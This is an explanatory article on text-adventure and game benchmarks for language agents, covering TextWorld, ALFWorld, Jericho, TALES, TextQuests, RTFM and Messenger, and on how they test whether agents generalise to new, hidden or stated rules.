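# Text and game benchmarks for language agents: how they test generalisation to new rules

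## What does it mean for an agent to face new rules?

A game benchmark for language agents is a standard set of games, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers use to compare programs that read and write language. Some benchmarks use old text adventures, others use board games, and many use small puzzles invented for the purpose. The programs are mostly large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to continue a passage and can therefore also read a game's description and write down a move. Researchers are usually less interested in finding the strongest player than in whether a program can cope with rules it has not met before, since it may win a familiar game because it has seen that game many times. What such a test measures depends a good deal on what counts as "new".

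### Games as environments

Researchers borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning (RL), the method of training a program by trial and error to collect more reward. The player is an *agent*, which receives an observation, chooses an action, and repeats this until the game ends. The *environment* is the program that holds the state of the game, applies the agent's actions, and returns the next observation and a number, the *reward*. The *dynamics* are the rules by which an action changes the state. The agent's *policy* is its way of choosing actions. An *episode* is one complete play, from the start to a win, a loss or a time limit. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives a trip through a maze as another example.

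*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which describes a software library that generates text games, uses the famous 1980 adventure Zork as an example. The player stands in a field west of a white house, reads that there is a small mailbox, and types a command to open it. The program replies that there is a leaflet inside. The command is the action and the reply is the observation. The state is everything the program tracks, including rooms the player has not yet entered. Points for solving puzzles and reaching new places can serve as the reward, though in most text games even perfect play earns them only about once every ten to twenty commands.

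Since the player never sees the whole state, Côté and colleagues treat a text game as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the game got there. A POMDP has these parts:

- $S$, the set of possible states, and $A$, the set of possible actions;
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (these are the dynamics);
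- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\Omega$, the set of possible observations, and $O$, the function that determines which of them the agent receives;
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, as large as possible.

Under partial observability, an agent has to act on its history. If it enters a room and sees a locked blue chest, for example, the sensible next move depends on whether it has already picked up a blue key, which the room's description may not mention. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. An agent that loses track of what it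 has tried has little chance of working out an unfamiliar rule from the results.

### Trained players and pretrained players

A traditional RL agent starts with no knowledge of the game. It plays many times and shifts its policy, usually the weights of a neural network, towards the actions that brought reward. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text but may never have practised the game. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), researchers prompted a language model to write 1,000 two-player games, trained RL players on them by having each play both sides for a million steps, and scored language models by how often they beat these players.

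To let a language model play, researchers describe the situation in the prompt and take the next action from the model's reply. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) also include the states, actions and rewards from earlier play in the prompt, and leave the model's weights unchanged. The model therefore reads its rewards, whereas the RL agent's rewards were used to update its weights. In simple environments, this method matched or beat traditional RL agents. They attribute this to the model's pretrained knowledge. The *harness*, the software around the model, determines how much of its earlier play the model sees.

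RL agents and language models also fail differently. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) compares a sudden rule change to playing with people who use house rules, and warns that even a small change can be catastrophic for an RL agent, whose policy is closely fitted to the mechanics of one game. Pretrained models have since made this failure look less inevitable. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without written instructions in which the agent must discover both the rules and the goal. Language models, however, start with expectations about how things like keys, chests and lamps work. These expectations help in most invented games but mislead the model when a designer has reversed them.

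This contrast has become less sharp. Li, Jin and colleagues describe a growing body of work that uses RL to train language models, whose actions are strings of words rather than moves from a short fixed list. A recent model may therefore have both read about games and practised playing them.

### What is new, how the agent learns of it, and when

Many different tests can be called tests of "new rules", as a small invented game shows. The player starts in the kitchen of a cottage, with a garden on one side and a cellar on the other. A locked chest in the cellar holds a coin, the key is in the garden, and the player wins by taking the coin within twenty commands. In a related game, the chest has no lock, but the cellar is dark and the player can do nothing there without the lamp from the kitchen. Suppose an agent has practised both games until it always wins.

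If the key moves to the kitchen and the chest to the garden, only the layout is new. An agent will still win if it has learned to find the key and then open the chest, but not if it has memorised a list of commands. Much research on generalisation in reinforcement learning has tested this kind of change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted 55 environments by what they vary. Of these, 42 varied the starting state, only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone.

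If the same game has both a locked chest and a dark cellar, the agent faces a new *combination* of rules that it knows but has never needed together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. Their example is a simulated world in which training varies friction under normal gravity, and gravity under normal friction, and the test then sets both low at the same time.

A new rule goes further. Suppose the lamp burns for only four commands after the player picks it up. The rooms and objects look the same, but an agent that takes the lamp on its way to the garden will be in the dark when it tries the lock. It has to fetch the key first and then the lamp. For values wholly outside training, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary RL policy to respond correctly, and they think some form of prior knowledge or adaptation is necessary. A language model has a lot of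 prior knowledge, including that lamps run out of oil, which may be why rules of this kind seem less difficult now than they did in 2021.

A designer who wants to test learning rather than background knowledge may choose a rule that contradicts common sense, such as a chest that opens only for a player who is not carrying the key. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 newly designed text games, deliberately uses rules like this. In one game, the player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. Li, Qiu and colleagues reason that when an agent improves at a familiar task, nobody can tell whether it has learned a rule or recalled one from pretraining. When the rule contradicts common knowledge, recall gives the wrong answer. Such rules are harder only for players with prior expectations, so an RL agent that had never encountered a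 key would have no more trouble with the reversed chest than with an ordinary one.

These cases cannot be strictly ranked by difficulty. Luo and colleagues point out that a new mode of a known game can change the rules substantially, while two games with different titles may share their controls and objectives.

How the agent learns of the rule can matter as much as the rule. In a *stated-rule test*, the instructions for the cottage would include the sentence "the chest opens only for a player who is not carrying the key", and the agent would have to read it, believe it and act on it. Without that sentence, the same game is a *hidden-rule test*. An agent that reaches the cellar with the key and lamp finds that the chest won't open. The cause could be the key, the lamp, the number of things it is carrying or the route it took. Dropping both objects opens the chest but leaves the reason unclear,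 so a careful player would drop one at a time. An agent can also win by accident. If it never looks for the key and goes down with only the lamp, it opens the chest at the first attempt without knowing that it did anything unusual. A win in a hidden-rule game is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found the rule.

Some tests give the agent partial information about the rules. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses decision tasks from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing instead of games. For each case the agent picks one of four actions, and a hidden rule determines which is best. The agent receives descriptions of four families of rule but not which family applies or which facts matter, and it can try cases of its own before it decides. The benchmark removes finished cases from the agent's view by default. Leaving them in view raised the average score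 by 9.4 points, on a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice 100. The models were better at reasoning from evidence they could see than at collecting it.

An agent may also never notice a hidden change. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) changed the rules of a simple grid world of rooms, doors and keys at a chosen episode, for instance so that the yellow key stopped working and the blue key opened the door. They distinguish changes that make the best solution longer (the door now needs two keys), leave it the same length (a different key) or shorten it (no key at all). An agent usually notices a change that lengthens the solution, because its old habit fails, but it may never notice one that shortens it. If the chest in the cottage loses its lock, an agent that always fetches the key will keep winning without discovering that the trip to the garden is unnecessary.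 In an extreme case from *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on. The agent cannot see the difference and can only find out by stepping on the lava, which its training taught it to avoid.

Finally, a rule can change during an episode. In the versions of the cottage so far, the rule holds from the first command to the last. Suppose instead that the cellar has a second chest. The first chest opens with the key in the ordinary way, and then the rule reverses without notice. The agent now has good evidence for a rule that no longer holds, and when the second chest stays shut, it must decide whether it made a mistake or the rule changed. Wang and colleagues include such an unannounced change in their standard test. Removing the change raised scores by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7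 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an openly available Chinese model. The weakest models gained less than one point, presumably because they had learned too little of the original rule for its reversal to matter. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a grid puzzle in which the dynamics can also change mid-episode and the agent must infer hidden rules as it goes.

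A rule change during play need not surprise the agent. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, which *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) uses to test language models, the rules are written on the board in blocks of text, and the player changes them by pushing the blocks. The agent can see all the rules and has to work out which ones would help it solve the puzzle.

### Zero-shot generalisation

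An agent shows *zero-shot generalisation* when it does well, without practice, in a *held-out game*, one that the researchers kept out of its training. The term has a more exact meaning in RL. Kirk and colleagues consider a collection of *instances*, concrete versions of a game, each determined by a variable $c$, the "context". The context may be as simple as the random number from which a program builds a level. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts, $C_{train}$, and score it on another, $C_{test}$, with no extra training on the test instances and no data from them beforehand. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the usual procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and then test on the full range of levels.

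Besides the test score, researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, the average reward on training instances minus the average reward on test instances. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement, since an agent that plays at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero.

Their definition allows the agent to learn during the test, but only within a single episode. If the agent in the cottage fails to open the chest while holding the key, then drops the key and succeeds, that is still zero-shot. If it runs out of commands and succeeds on the second attempt because it remembers the first, it has learned from experience, which is not zero-shot. Li, Qiu and colleagues measure this kind of learning, and give their agents five or ten episodes of each game.

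The formalism fixes the context for the length of an episode, so it cannot represent a rule that reverses halfway through as a change of context. The current rule can instead be treated as a hidden part of the state that changes during the episode. Any hidden rule can be modelled this way, so the distinction between a new rule and an unseen fact depends partly on how the problem is modelled. Either way, something the agent cannot see determines what its actions do.

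The definition is hard to apply to a pretrained language model, because $C_{train}$ is then everything the model was trained on, and few people know what that was. A game missing from the researchers' own training set may still be in the model's, a problem known as *contamination*. Researchers can safely call a game "held-out" only if it was created after the model was trained or has never been public.

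The kind of generalisation a benchmark tests also depends on what researchers hold out from training. Procgen's unseen levels test whether an agent can handle new layouts under the same rules. Holding out a whole game is a broader test, but Luo and colleagues caution that an agent may succeed through skills the games share, such as navigation or using objects, so its success may be weak evidence that it can reason with unfamiliar rules.

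### Why games

It is hard to test agents in real work, although that would be a more natural place to look for new rules. Li, Jin and colleagues list the obstacles as cost, safety, privacy and the difficulty of repeating real situations. For example, it would be unsafe to let an untested program learn to drive on a public road. Games are cheap by comparison. Generating the 1,000 two-player games cost $1,162.

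A game also computes its own score, so a benchmark can run thousands of episodes without a human judge. Li, Qiu and colleagues made their games deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. They can therefore replay an agent's moves, put another agent in the same position and find where a plan went wrong. In half of their games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same, which separates agents that have learned the rule from those that have memorised a winning sequence.

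The strongest reason to test agents in text games is that researchers can control what changes. With *TextWorld*, they can set the number of rooms and the length of a quest, or change only the names of the objects. They can also give the agent a full description of the state, so that the test doesn't depend on exploration. In the cottage example, the ordinary chest and the reversed one differ by one line of code. If an agent wins with the ordinary chest and loses with the reversed one, over enough episodes to rule out luck, the changed rule is the cause. Changes in an office or a hospital are rarely this isolated.

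Many game environments generate each level from a random seed and give researchers no other control over it. Researchers can then test on more levels, but they cannot say how those levels differ from the training levels, and so may not know whether any of them contains a new rule. Kirk and colleagues advise designers to combine random generation, for variety, with explicit settings for the factors under study.

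## What do text adventure games measure?

Players start a text adventure without a map. In most benchmarks built from these games, the map, objects and quest change from game to game, but keys, doors and containers work the same way. A high score is therefore better evidence of exploration, memory and long planning than of adaptation to new rules. The main exceptions are puzzles in games that people wrote for human players. These puzzles often have their own rules, but the usual scores do not separate them from the rest of the game.

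### From typed commands to a score

A text adventure can become an environment for agents with little change, because it already has a *parser*, which matches what the player types to an action the program can carry out. Nearly all parsers accept "take" and "go", but only some accept "tickle" or "bribe". Côté and colleagues consider finding out which commands a game understands one of the biggest challenges for a player.

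*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a vocabulary of 700 words allows $700^4$, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. The parser would accept perhaps 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred would have any effect in the player's current situation. An RL agent trained from scratch has no reason to try opening a chest before eating it, but a pretrained language model does, which makes useful commands much easier to find.

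Text adventure games are also difficult because the agent sees only part of the game's state and rarely receives rewards. Going north and then south does not always lead back to the same place, and a switch that seems to do nothing can be essential to winning. An agent would face these difficulties even if it knew the game's rules perfectly.

### Games that a program writes

TextWorld generates each game to a researcher's specification. It first lays out the rooms by a random walk on a grid, where a smaller grid gives a more compact map with more loops. It then spreads objects evenly across the rooms, including containers such as a fridge, surfaces such as a table, and things the player can carry.

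Internally, the state of the game is a collection of logical facts. If the player P is in a kitchen where an open fridge holds an apple, the facts include at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), open(fridge) and in(apple, fridge). Each rule lists the facts an action needs and the facts it leaves behind. The rule for taking food $F$ out of a container $C$ in room $R$ is, in simplified notation:

$$\text{at}(P,R),\ \text{at}(C,R),\ \text{open}(C),\ \text{in}(F,C)\ \longrightarrow\ \text{at}(P,R),\ \text{at}(C,R),\ \text{open}(C),\ \text{in}(F,I)$$

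Here $I$ is the player's inventory. The action replaces the fact that the apple is in the fridge with the fact that the player has it. If the fridge is closed, one of the required facts is missing and the action is unavailable.

The generator makes a quest by chaining such actions, each of which needs a fact produced by the one before. The player must open the fridge to take the apple, and take the apple to eat it. The generator can also build the chain backwards from the goal. For a quest that ends with eating the apple, it puts the apple in the player's inventory, creates a fridge, moves the apple into it, and closes the fridge. This gives the starting position, and a solution exists because the generator has just traced it in reverse. A grammar then turns the facts into sentences and names the objects. A key always shares its adjective with whatever it opens, so a red key fits a red chest.

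Researchers can adjust the difficulty in many ways. They can make the map larger or the quest longer, and they can have the instructions describe every action, only the last one, or none. They can let the agent choose from a list of commands instead of typing its own. They can also reward the agent before it finishes the quest. The program keeps track of a sequence of commands that would win from the current position, and gives a positive reward when the agent's move shortens that sequence and a negative one when it lengthens it.

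None of these settings changes how the world works. Côté and colleagues describe their library as a sandbox in which "predefined dynamics" govern all the games, and they intend agents to learn those dynamics by playing many games. In the cottage example, TextWorld could generate any number of cottages with the key in a different room, but a chest that opens only for a player without the key would appear only if somebody wrote that rule. This is possible because the rules are stored separately from the maps, but the standard games aren't meant for it.

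### Seen and unseen rooms

ALFWorld turns a simulated household into a text game in which the agent does chores and earns a single reward at the end for completing them. Its *seen* test set uses rooms from the training games, with the objects in other places. Its *unseen* test set uses rooms that never occur in training and have their own furniture and layout. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite that combines several older benchmarks, includes games of both kinds. In one seen game the agent has to heat an apple and put it on a dining table. In one unseen game it has to heat an apple, which works the same way, and put it in the fridge of a different kitchen.

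An agent in ALFWorld can hold only one object at a time, and the reply to any failed command is just that nothing happens, so a newcomer has to guess what went wrong. These rules also apply in the training games, so an agent that has practised will already know them.

ScienceWorld has 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as melting lead. Each task has many variations, which differ in details such as the substance or the agent's starting room, and agents are tested on variations they were not trained on. An agent trained to melt one substance may therefore be tested on another. A new substance is closer to a new rule than a new kitchen is, because it may melt at a different temperature or need a hotter source of heat. However, the rule that heat melts things still applies, and it already appears in a language model's pretraining text.

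The split between seen and unseen rooms makes sense for an agent that trains on the games. A language model that has never practised them has no experience of either set, so its performance depends on how much it already knows about kitchens. The split is therefore not very informative for such a model. In Cui and colleagues' results, the best models complete every ALFWorld game tested.

### Games that people wrote for people

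Hausknecht and colleagues built *Jericho*, software that connects agents to existing text adventures. Its games include Infocom's commercial titles from the 1980s, such as Zork and The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy, and later works by amateurs. The games range from dungeon exploration to mystery and comedy, and were not written to test software.

Because these games are hard, Jericho offers optional aids, which Hausknecht and colleagues call handicaps and ask researchers to report. One is a set of command templates, such as "put (blank) in (blank)". With about 200 templates and 700 words to fill the blanks, the number of possible commands falls from 240 billion to 98 million. Another is a list of *valid actions*, those that would change the state of the game. To compile it, the program saves the game, tries a template with some of the objects present, checks whether the state has changed,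 restores the saved game, and tries the next combination.

This list seriously weakens a test of new rules because it can reveal them. In the cottage with the reversed chest, it would include "open chest" when the player arrives without the key and omit it when the player is carrying the key, so the agent could learn the rule without trying to open the chest. Saved states help less, because the agent still has to choose what to try, but they let it test an idea and undo a mistake.

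Games also award points on very different scales, so Hausknecht and colleagues divide an agent's points in each game by the maximum and average the results over all $N$ games:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N}\frac{\text{points}_g}{\text{maximum}_g}$$

If an agent earns 40 of the 350 points in Zork I and 3 of the 7 points in Zork III, its normalised scores are 11.4 and 42.9, which average 27.1. Adding the points together would instead give 43 out of 357, or 12.0%. Averaging the normalised scores gives each game equal weight, but it makes one point in Zork III worth as much as 50 points in Zork I.

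In the 2019 experiments on 32 games, an agent that picked at random from a dozen or so basic commands scored 1.8%. The best RL agent, which chose from the valid-action list, scored 10.7%. Hausknecht and colleagues trained and tested it on the same game, so its score measured learning through practice, not performance on an unfamiliar game. Only an agent called NAIL was tested on games new to it. It relied on hand-written heuristics, used no aids, played each game once, and scored 4.9%. Language models have since beaten all of these scores without practising the games in the experiment, though some had already encountered text about them.

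### TALES: one setup for five collections

Cui and colleagues put 122 tasks from TextWorld, a faster reimplementation called TextWorldExpress, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho into one suite. They give the model a short instruction to play for the highest score and to type "help" when stuck. They withhold aids such as a list of the commands available at each step, because they had found that these distort comparisons. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 18% on the TextWorld games with the bare instruction and 39% with the list.

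Each agent normally gets 100 commands per game. The table shows results from the December 2026 version, as percentages of the available points. On Jericho and on the suite as a whole, even a player following a written solution, or *walkthrough*, scores below 100%, because many of the games take more than 100 commands to finish.

| Player | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho | Whole suite |
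|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 22.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 16.9 | 61.3 |
| o3 (2025) | 100.0 | 91.9 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.6 | 80.6 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 40.6 |
| Walkthrough | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 81.5 |

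The suite's score is an average over tasks, so Jericho's 54 games have less than half the weight. For Claude Fable 5 the calculation is $(10 \times 100 + 16 \times 100 + 12 \times 100 + 30 \times 93.3 + 54 \times 22.8)/122 = 64.2$. On an earlier leaderboard, Microsoft's *tale suite*, o3 led with 58.7. There has been much more progress since then than this small rise suggests, because the easier collections were already close to their maximum scores and the limit of 100 commands lowers the Jericho scores.

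To test the strongest models for longer, Cui and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 use 500 commands in each Jericho game, without saving or undoing. GPT-6 Astra's average score rose from 24.9 at 100 commands to 66.9 at 500, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 20.0 to 57.0. A walkthrough scores 95.8 in 500 commands. Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in Zork I in all five attempts. In an earlier trial with 1,000 commands, o3 earned about a fifth of the points.

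The remaining failures are mostly in long games. In the 20 games whose walkthroughs collect every point within 100 commands, GPT-6 Astra earned 98% of the points on average, based on Cui and colleagues' figures for each game. In the other 34, it earned 49%. Longer games also contain more puzzles, so length alone may not be the cause. But if strange rules were the main obstacle, the short games would probably cause more trouble than they do.

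Cui and colleagues also looked at how agents fail. Their automatic detector for "rule learning" failures counts only cases where an agent keeps typing the same command after the game has rejected it, or falls into a loop. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, once prayed in Zork I for 36 commands in a row because the game had replied that prayers may be answered if one prays enough. Avoiding such loops shows that an agent responds to feedback, which is necessary for learning a rule, but doesn't show that it can work out an unfamiliar one. Among seven models that were allowed 300 commands instead of 100, those that repeated failed commands most often in the easier games tended to gain least from the extra commands.

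They count a separate kind of failure when an agent refers to something that is not there, such as an object it left two rooms ago. The ten best models average 4.4 to 9.5 failures of both kinds per game, compared with a median of 32 across all configurations tested. Poor choices of strategy are harder to count, because an agent that wanders may be wasting moves or exploring sensibly, depending on what it already knows.

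One game in TALES, Simon Says, has no world to understand. The agent repeats a sequence of up to 100 actions, and in some versions it sees the list only at the start. Across models, the average score in this game has a correlation of 0.79 with the score for the whole suite. This doesn't prove that TALES is mainly a memory test, because better models tend to be better at everything and nine of the suite's 122 tasks are versions of Simon Says. But it is what one would expect if keeping track of a long record mattered more in these games than discovering how they work.

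### TextQuests: the same puzzles with and without hints

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. It uses 25 Infocom games, which can take a person more than 30 hours, and runs each model through every game twice. In one run, the model receives only the printed material that came in the original box. In the other, it also has the complete InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, which reveal the answer to each puzzle in stages. Neither run allows external tools such as a notepad or a route-finding program. The model sees the full record of its play, up to 500 commands, and can return to any earlier point in the game.

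Phan and colleagues marked the essential steps in each game and score each agent by the largest share of these steps it completes. They do not use the games' own points, because designers often gave points for exploring rather than for advancing the story. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 37.8% without hints and 71.2% with them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 33.9% and 68.0%. No model finished a game without hints, and GPT-5 finished five with them.

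Newer models have almost certainly passed these figures. Jericho includes 17 of these 25 games, and in the 500-command runs GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 51% of the points in those 17, with no hints and no way of going back. This comparison is rough because points and story steps are different measures.

Some human-written text adventures contain new rules, which the hints describe. In Zork I, the player can open a dam by turning a bolt with a wrench, but only after activating a control panel, and a green bubble lights up when the panel is active. In Wishbringer, a magic stone grants a wish for rain only to somebody who has an umbrella. Ordinary knowledge would not tell a player about the umbrella, and a first-time player of Zork I has to find out how that particular dam works.

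The gap between the two runs, 33 points for GPT-5, gives a rough idea of how much such discoveries matter. The hints also reveal where to go and which objects to keep, so some of those points must come from easier exploration and better planning. Even with the hints, GPT-5 fell 29 points short of a full score. The mistakes that Phan and colleagues describe suggest that knowing the rules does an agent little good if it cannot keep track of a long game. In Zork I, models misremembered the room in which they had dropped a matchbook. In Wishbringer, most climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had typed. Weak models barely benefited from the hints, with Llama 4 Scout rising from 4.8% to 7.7%.

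### Rules that belong to a single puzzle

When a human-written game has a rule of its own, the rule usually affects only a small part of the game. The umbrella matters to one wish, while doors, containers and movement follow the conventions of the genre. An agent that fails to discover such a rule loses the points for that puzzle but can often collect others elsewhere. An agent that solves the puzzle may have reasoned its way there, tried every object in turn, or remembered a published walkthrough, and it gets the same score in each case. Scores on these games are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent adapts to new rules, however difficult the games are.

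Individual puzzles can be more informative than averages, especially in games that few people have written about. Cui and colleagues describe a run of GPT-6 Astra in Break-In, a little-documented adventure outside their suite, with the built-in hints turned off. A cockerel guards a chicken coop. At command 177, the model connected a red hat with a rooster's red comb in its reasoning. Forty commands later it put on the hat, and the cockerel inspected its head and let it into the coop. The agent worked out an unstated rule by analogy with something it knew. This is one puzzle in one run, though, and nobody has counted how often models solve such puzzles.

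Private games offer similar evidence. The LessWrong post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a purpose-built dungeon of ten rooms in which the player has to find three keys. The hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player fits a handle to a crank next door and turns it, so the map depends on the player's actions. The author had tried successive models since April, and Claude Opus 5 was the first to escape, using the author's own harness. A rotating room is less common than a locked door, but the game combines it with a search for keys, so a win or a loss does not show which part decided the outcome. To find out, the author would need a second version of the dungeon in which the room stays still.

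## Can an agent play a new game by reading its rules?

A stated-rule test mainly tests reading, because the agent has to find the relevant sentence and connect its words with the things in the game. Researchers worked on this before large language models existed. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes an agent, first presented in 2011, that played the strategy game Civilization II with help from its official manual. At each step, the agent simulated 500 continuations in Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, and used features of the manual's sentences to judge which actions were promising.

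The agent played better with the Civilization manual, which has 2,083 sentences, or about 35,000 words. But Civilization has the same rules every time, so an agent could learn them through enough practice without the manual. To test whether an agent can play a new game by reading its rules, researchers need rules that change from one game to the next and a text that changes with them. Two small games, Read to Fight Monsters and Messenger, meet this requirement.

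### Read to Fight Monsters

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced a game on a small grid with two monsters and two items. Each monster has an element, such as fire or poison, and belongs to a team. Each item has a modifier, such as "fanatical" or "arcane", which beats certain elements. The agent sees the grid as words, so a cell may read "fire goblin". It also receives a short goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest, and a document that lists which monsters belong to which team and which modifiers beat which element. The agent picks up an item or fights a monster by entering its cell, and it can carry only one item at a time. It earns +1 for beating the right monster and −1 for losing.

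The program generates the rules and the document together. For every episode it picks monsters, teams, modifiers and elements, and randomly assigns monsters to teams and modifiers to elements. It inserts these assignments into human-written sentence templates and shuffles the sentences. It then places four things on the grid: a target monster from the team in the goal, an item that beats it, a distractor monster from another team, and an item that beats the distractor. This gives more than two million possible games, not counting differences in wording. No assignment of monsters, teams, modifiers and elements occurs in both the training games and the test games, so an agent cannot win the test games by remembering which item beat which monster.

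In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer, and the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent has to look up the Order's members (goblin, jaguar and ghost) and work out that its target is the fire goblin. It then has to look up what beats fire (fanatical and shimmering items), fetch the fanatical sword, and walk into the goblin. In the full game the monsters move towards the player 60% of the time, so the agent must also dodge both until it has the sword.

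An agent that chose an item and a monster at random in this game would get each right half the time and win about a quarter of its games. An agent that worked out the right monster but guessed the item would win about half. Both win rates appear repeatedly in the results.

### How txt2π reads

Zhong and colleagues also built an agent for the game, txt2π, which they trained from scratch with RL. It is a neural network that represents every cell of the grid, and every passage of text, as lists of numbers called features. An earlier technique, feature-wise linear modulation or FiLM, lets a text influence what a network makes of an image by scaling and shifting the image's features:

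$$V_{\text{vis}} = \text{ReLU}\big((1+\gamma)\cdot \text{Conv}(X_{\text{vis}}) + \beta\big),\qquad \gamma = W_\gamma x_{\text{text}} + b_\gamma,\quad \beta = W_\beta x_{\text{text}} + b_\beta$$

Here $X_{\text{vis}}$ holds the features of the grid and $x_{\text{text}}$ those of the text. Conv combines each cell with its neighbours, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network learns the weights $W$ and $b$. For instance, if the text makes $\gamma$ large for a feature that responds to goblins, goblins will have more influence on the agent's choice of move.

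In RTFM, the grid must also influence how the agent reads the text, because the relevant sentence depends on which monster is on the grid. The agent's layers, called FiLM², therefore scale and shift the text features according to the grid, as well as the grid features according to the text. The network reads the document once using the goal, to find the team, and again at each of its five FiLM² layers using what the previous layer extracted from the grid. This roughly matches the chain of look-ups that the game requires.

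To test whether each part was necessary, Zhong and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained the agents on the simplest version of the game, with stationary monsters and one member per team. Without any one of the goal-directed reading, the grid-directed reading or the influence of grid on text, the agents' win rate levelled off at about 50%. They often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster. A plain convolutional network given the same text won 24% of its training games and 25% of games with unseen rules, which is what guessing would give.

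### Training in steps, and the result on unseen rules

The complete txt2π mastered the simplest version, winning 84% of its training games on average, but not the full game, which adds moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied sentences. When trained directly on the full 6 × 6 game, it won only 23% of games. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a *curriculum*, in which training starts with easy versions and adds one difficulty at a time. An agent that first learned the simplest version won 40% of full games. Adding a stage with moving monsters raised this to 43%, and adding another with larger teams raised it to 65%. The first stage took 100 million frames of play, and each later stage took 50 million.

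The agent with this training won 55% of its games with unseen rules, and it did equally well on the larger 10 × 10 grid. A version that finished its training on the larger grid won 61% of its training games and 43% of games with unseen rules. These results are well above guessing, so the agent was using the document. However, the five training runs varied a lot. Agents from the better runs consistently fetched the right item and avoided the distractor, while those from the worse runs sometimes took the wrong item or ran from the monsters until time was up. Human players could solve the game consistently.

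### Messenger: when the words do not match the symbols

RTFM helps the agent a good deal by using the same words on the grid as in the document, such as "goblin". *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduces Messenger, a game without this help. Its grid shows arbitrary symbols, such as the number 2, and the agent has to learn from play that this symbol is what the manual calls a dog. Linking words to the things they describe is known as *grounding*.

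Each entity on the grid has one of three roles: *message*, *goal* or *enemy*. The agent must collect the message and take it to the goal without touching an enemy. It earns 0.5 for collecting the message and 1 for delivering it. If it touches an enemy or reaches the goal without the message, it loses and receives −1. There are twelve kinds of entity, including a bird, a mage and a ship, and each may stand still, chase the agent or flee from it. Two games can look identical on the grid but assign different roles, so an agent that ignores the manual cannot win consistently.

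Hanjie and colleagues paid online workers to paraphrase sentences about the entities, and collected 5,316 different descriptions. A plane may be called an "airliner" or a "flying machine", and the agent must not confuse it with a bird, which may be called a "winged creature". Some workers made typing errors, and a sentence that says "plan" instead of "plane" is useless. Most manuals have 30 to 60 words.

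The benchmark divides the possible games into 44 for training, 32 for validation (choosing the best version of each agent) and 32 for testing. An entity that is the message or the goal in a test game never has that role in training, so an agent that has learned to run to the dog because the dog was often the goal will run to the wrong entity. The benchmark also reserves nearly half of the descriptions for validation and testing, so the wording is new as well.

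### How counting words can replace reading

An agent might learn what each symbol stands for without understanding the game. Suppose one game contains a plane, a thief and a ship, and another contains a plane, a queen and a robot. Only the plane's symbol appears in both games, and "aircraft" may be the only name that appears in both manuals. Given enough games, a program can match symbols to words by counting how often they occur together, much as early translation software matched words between languages.

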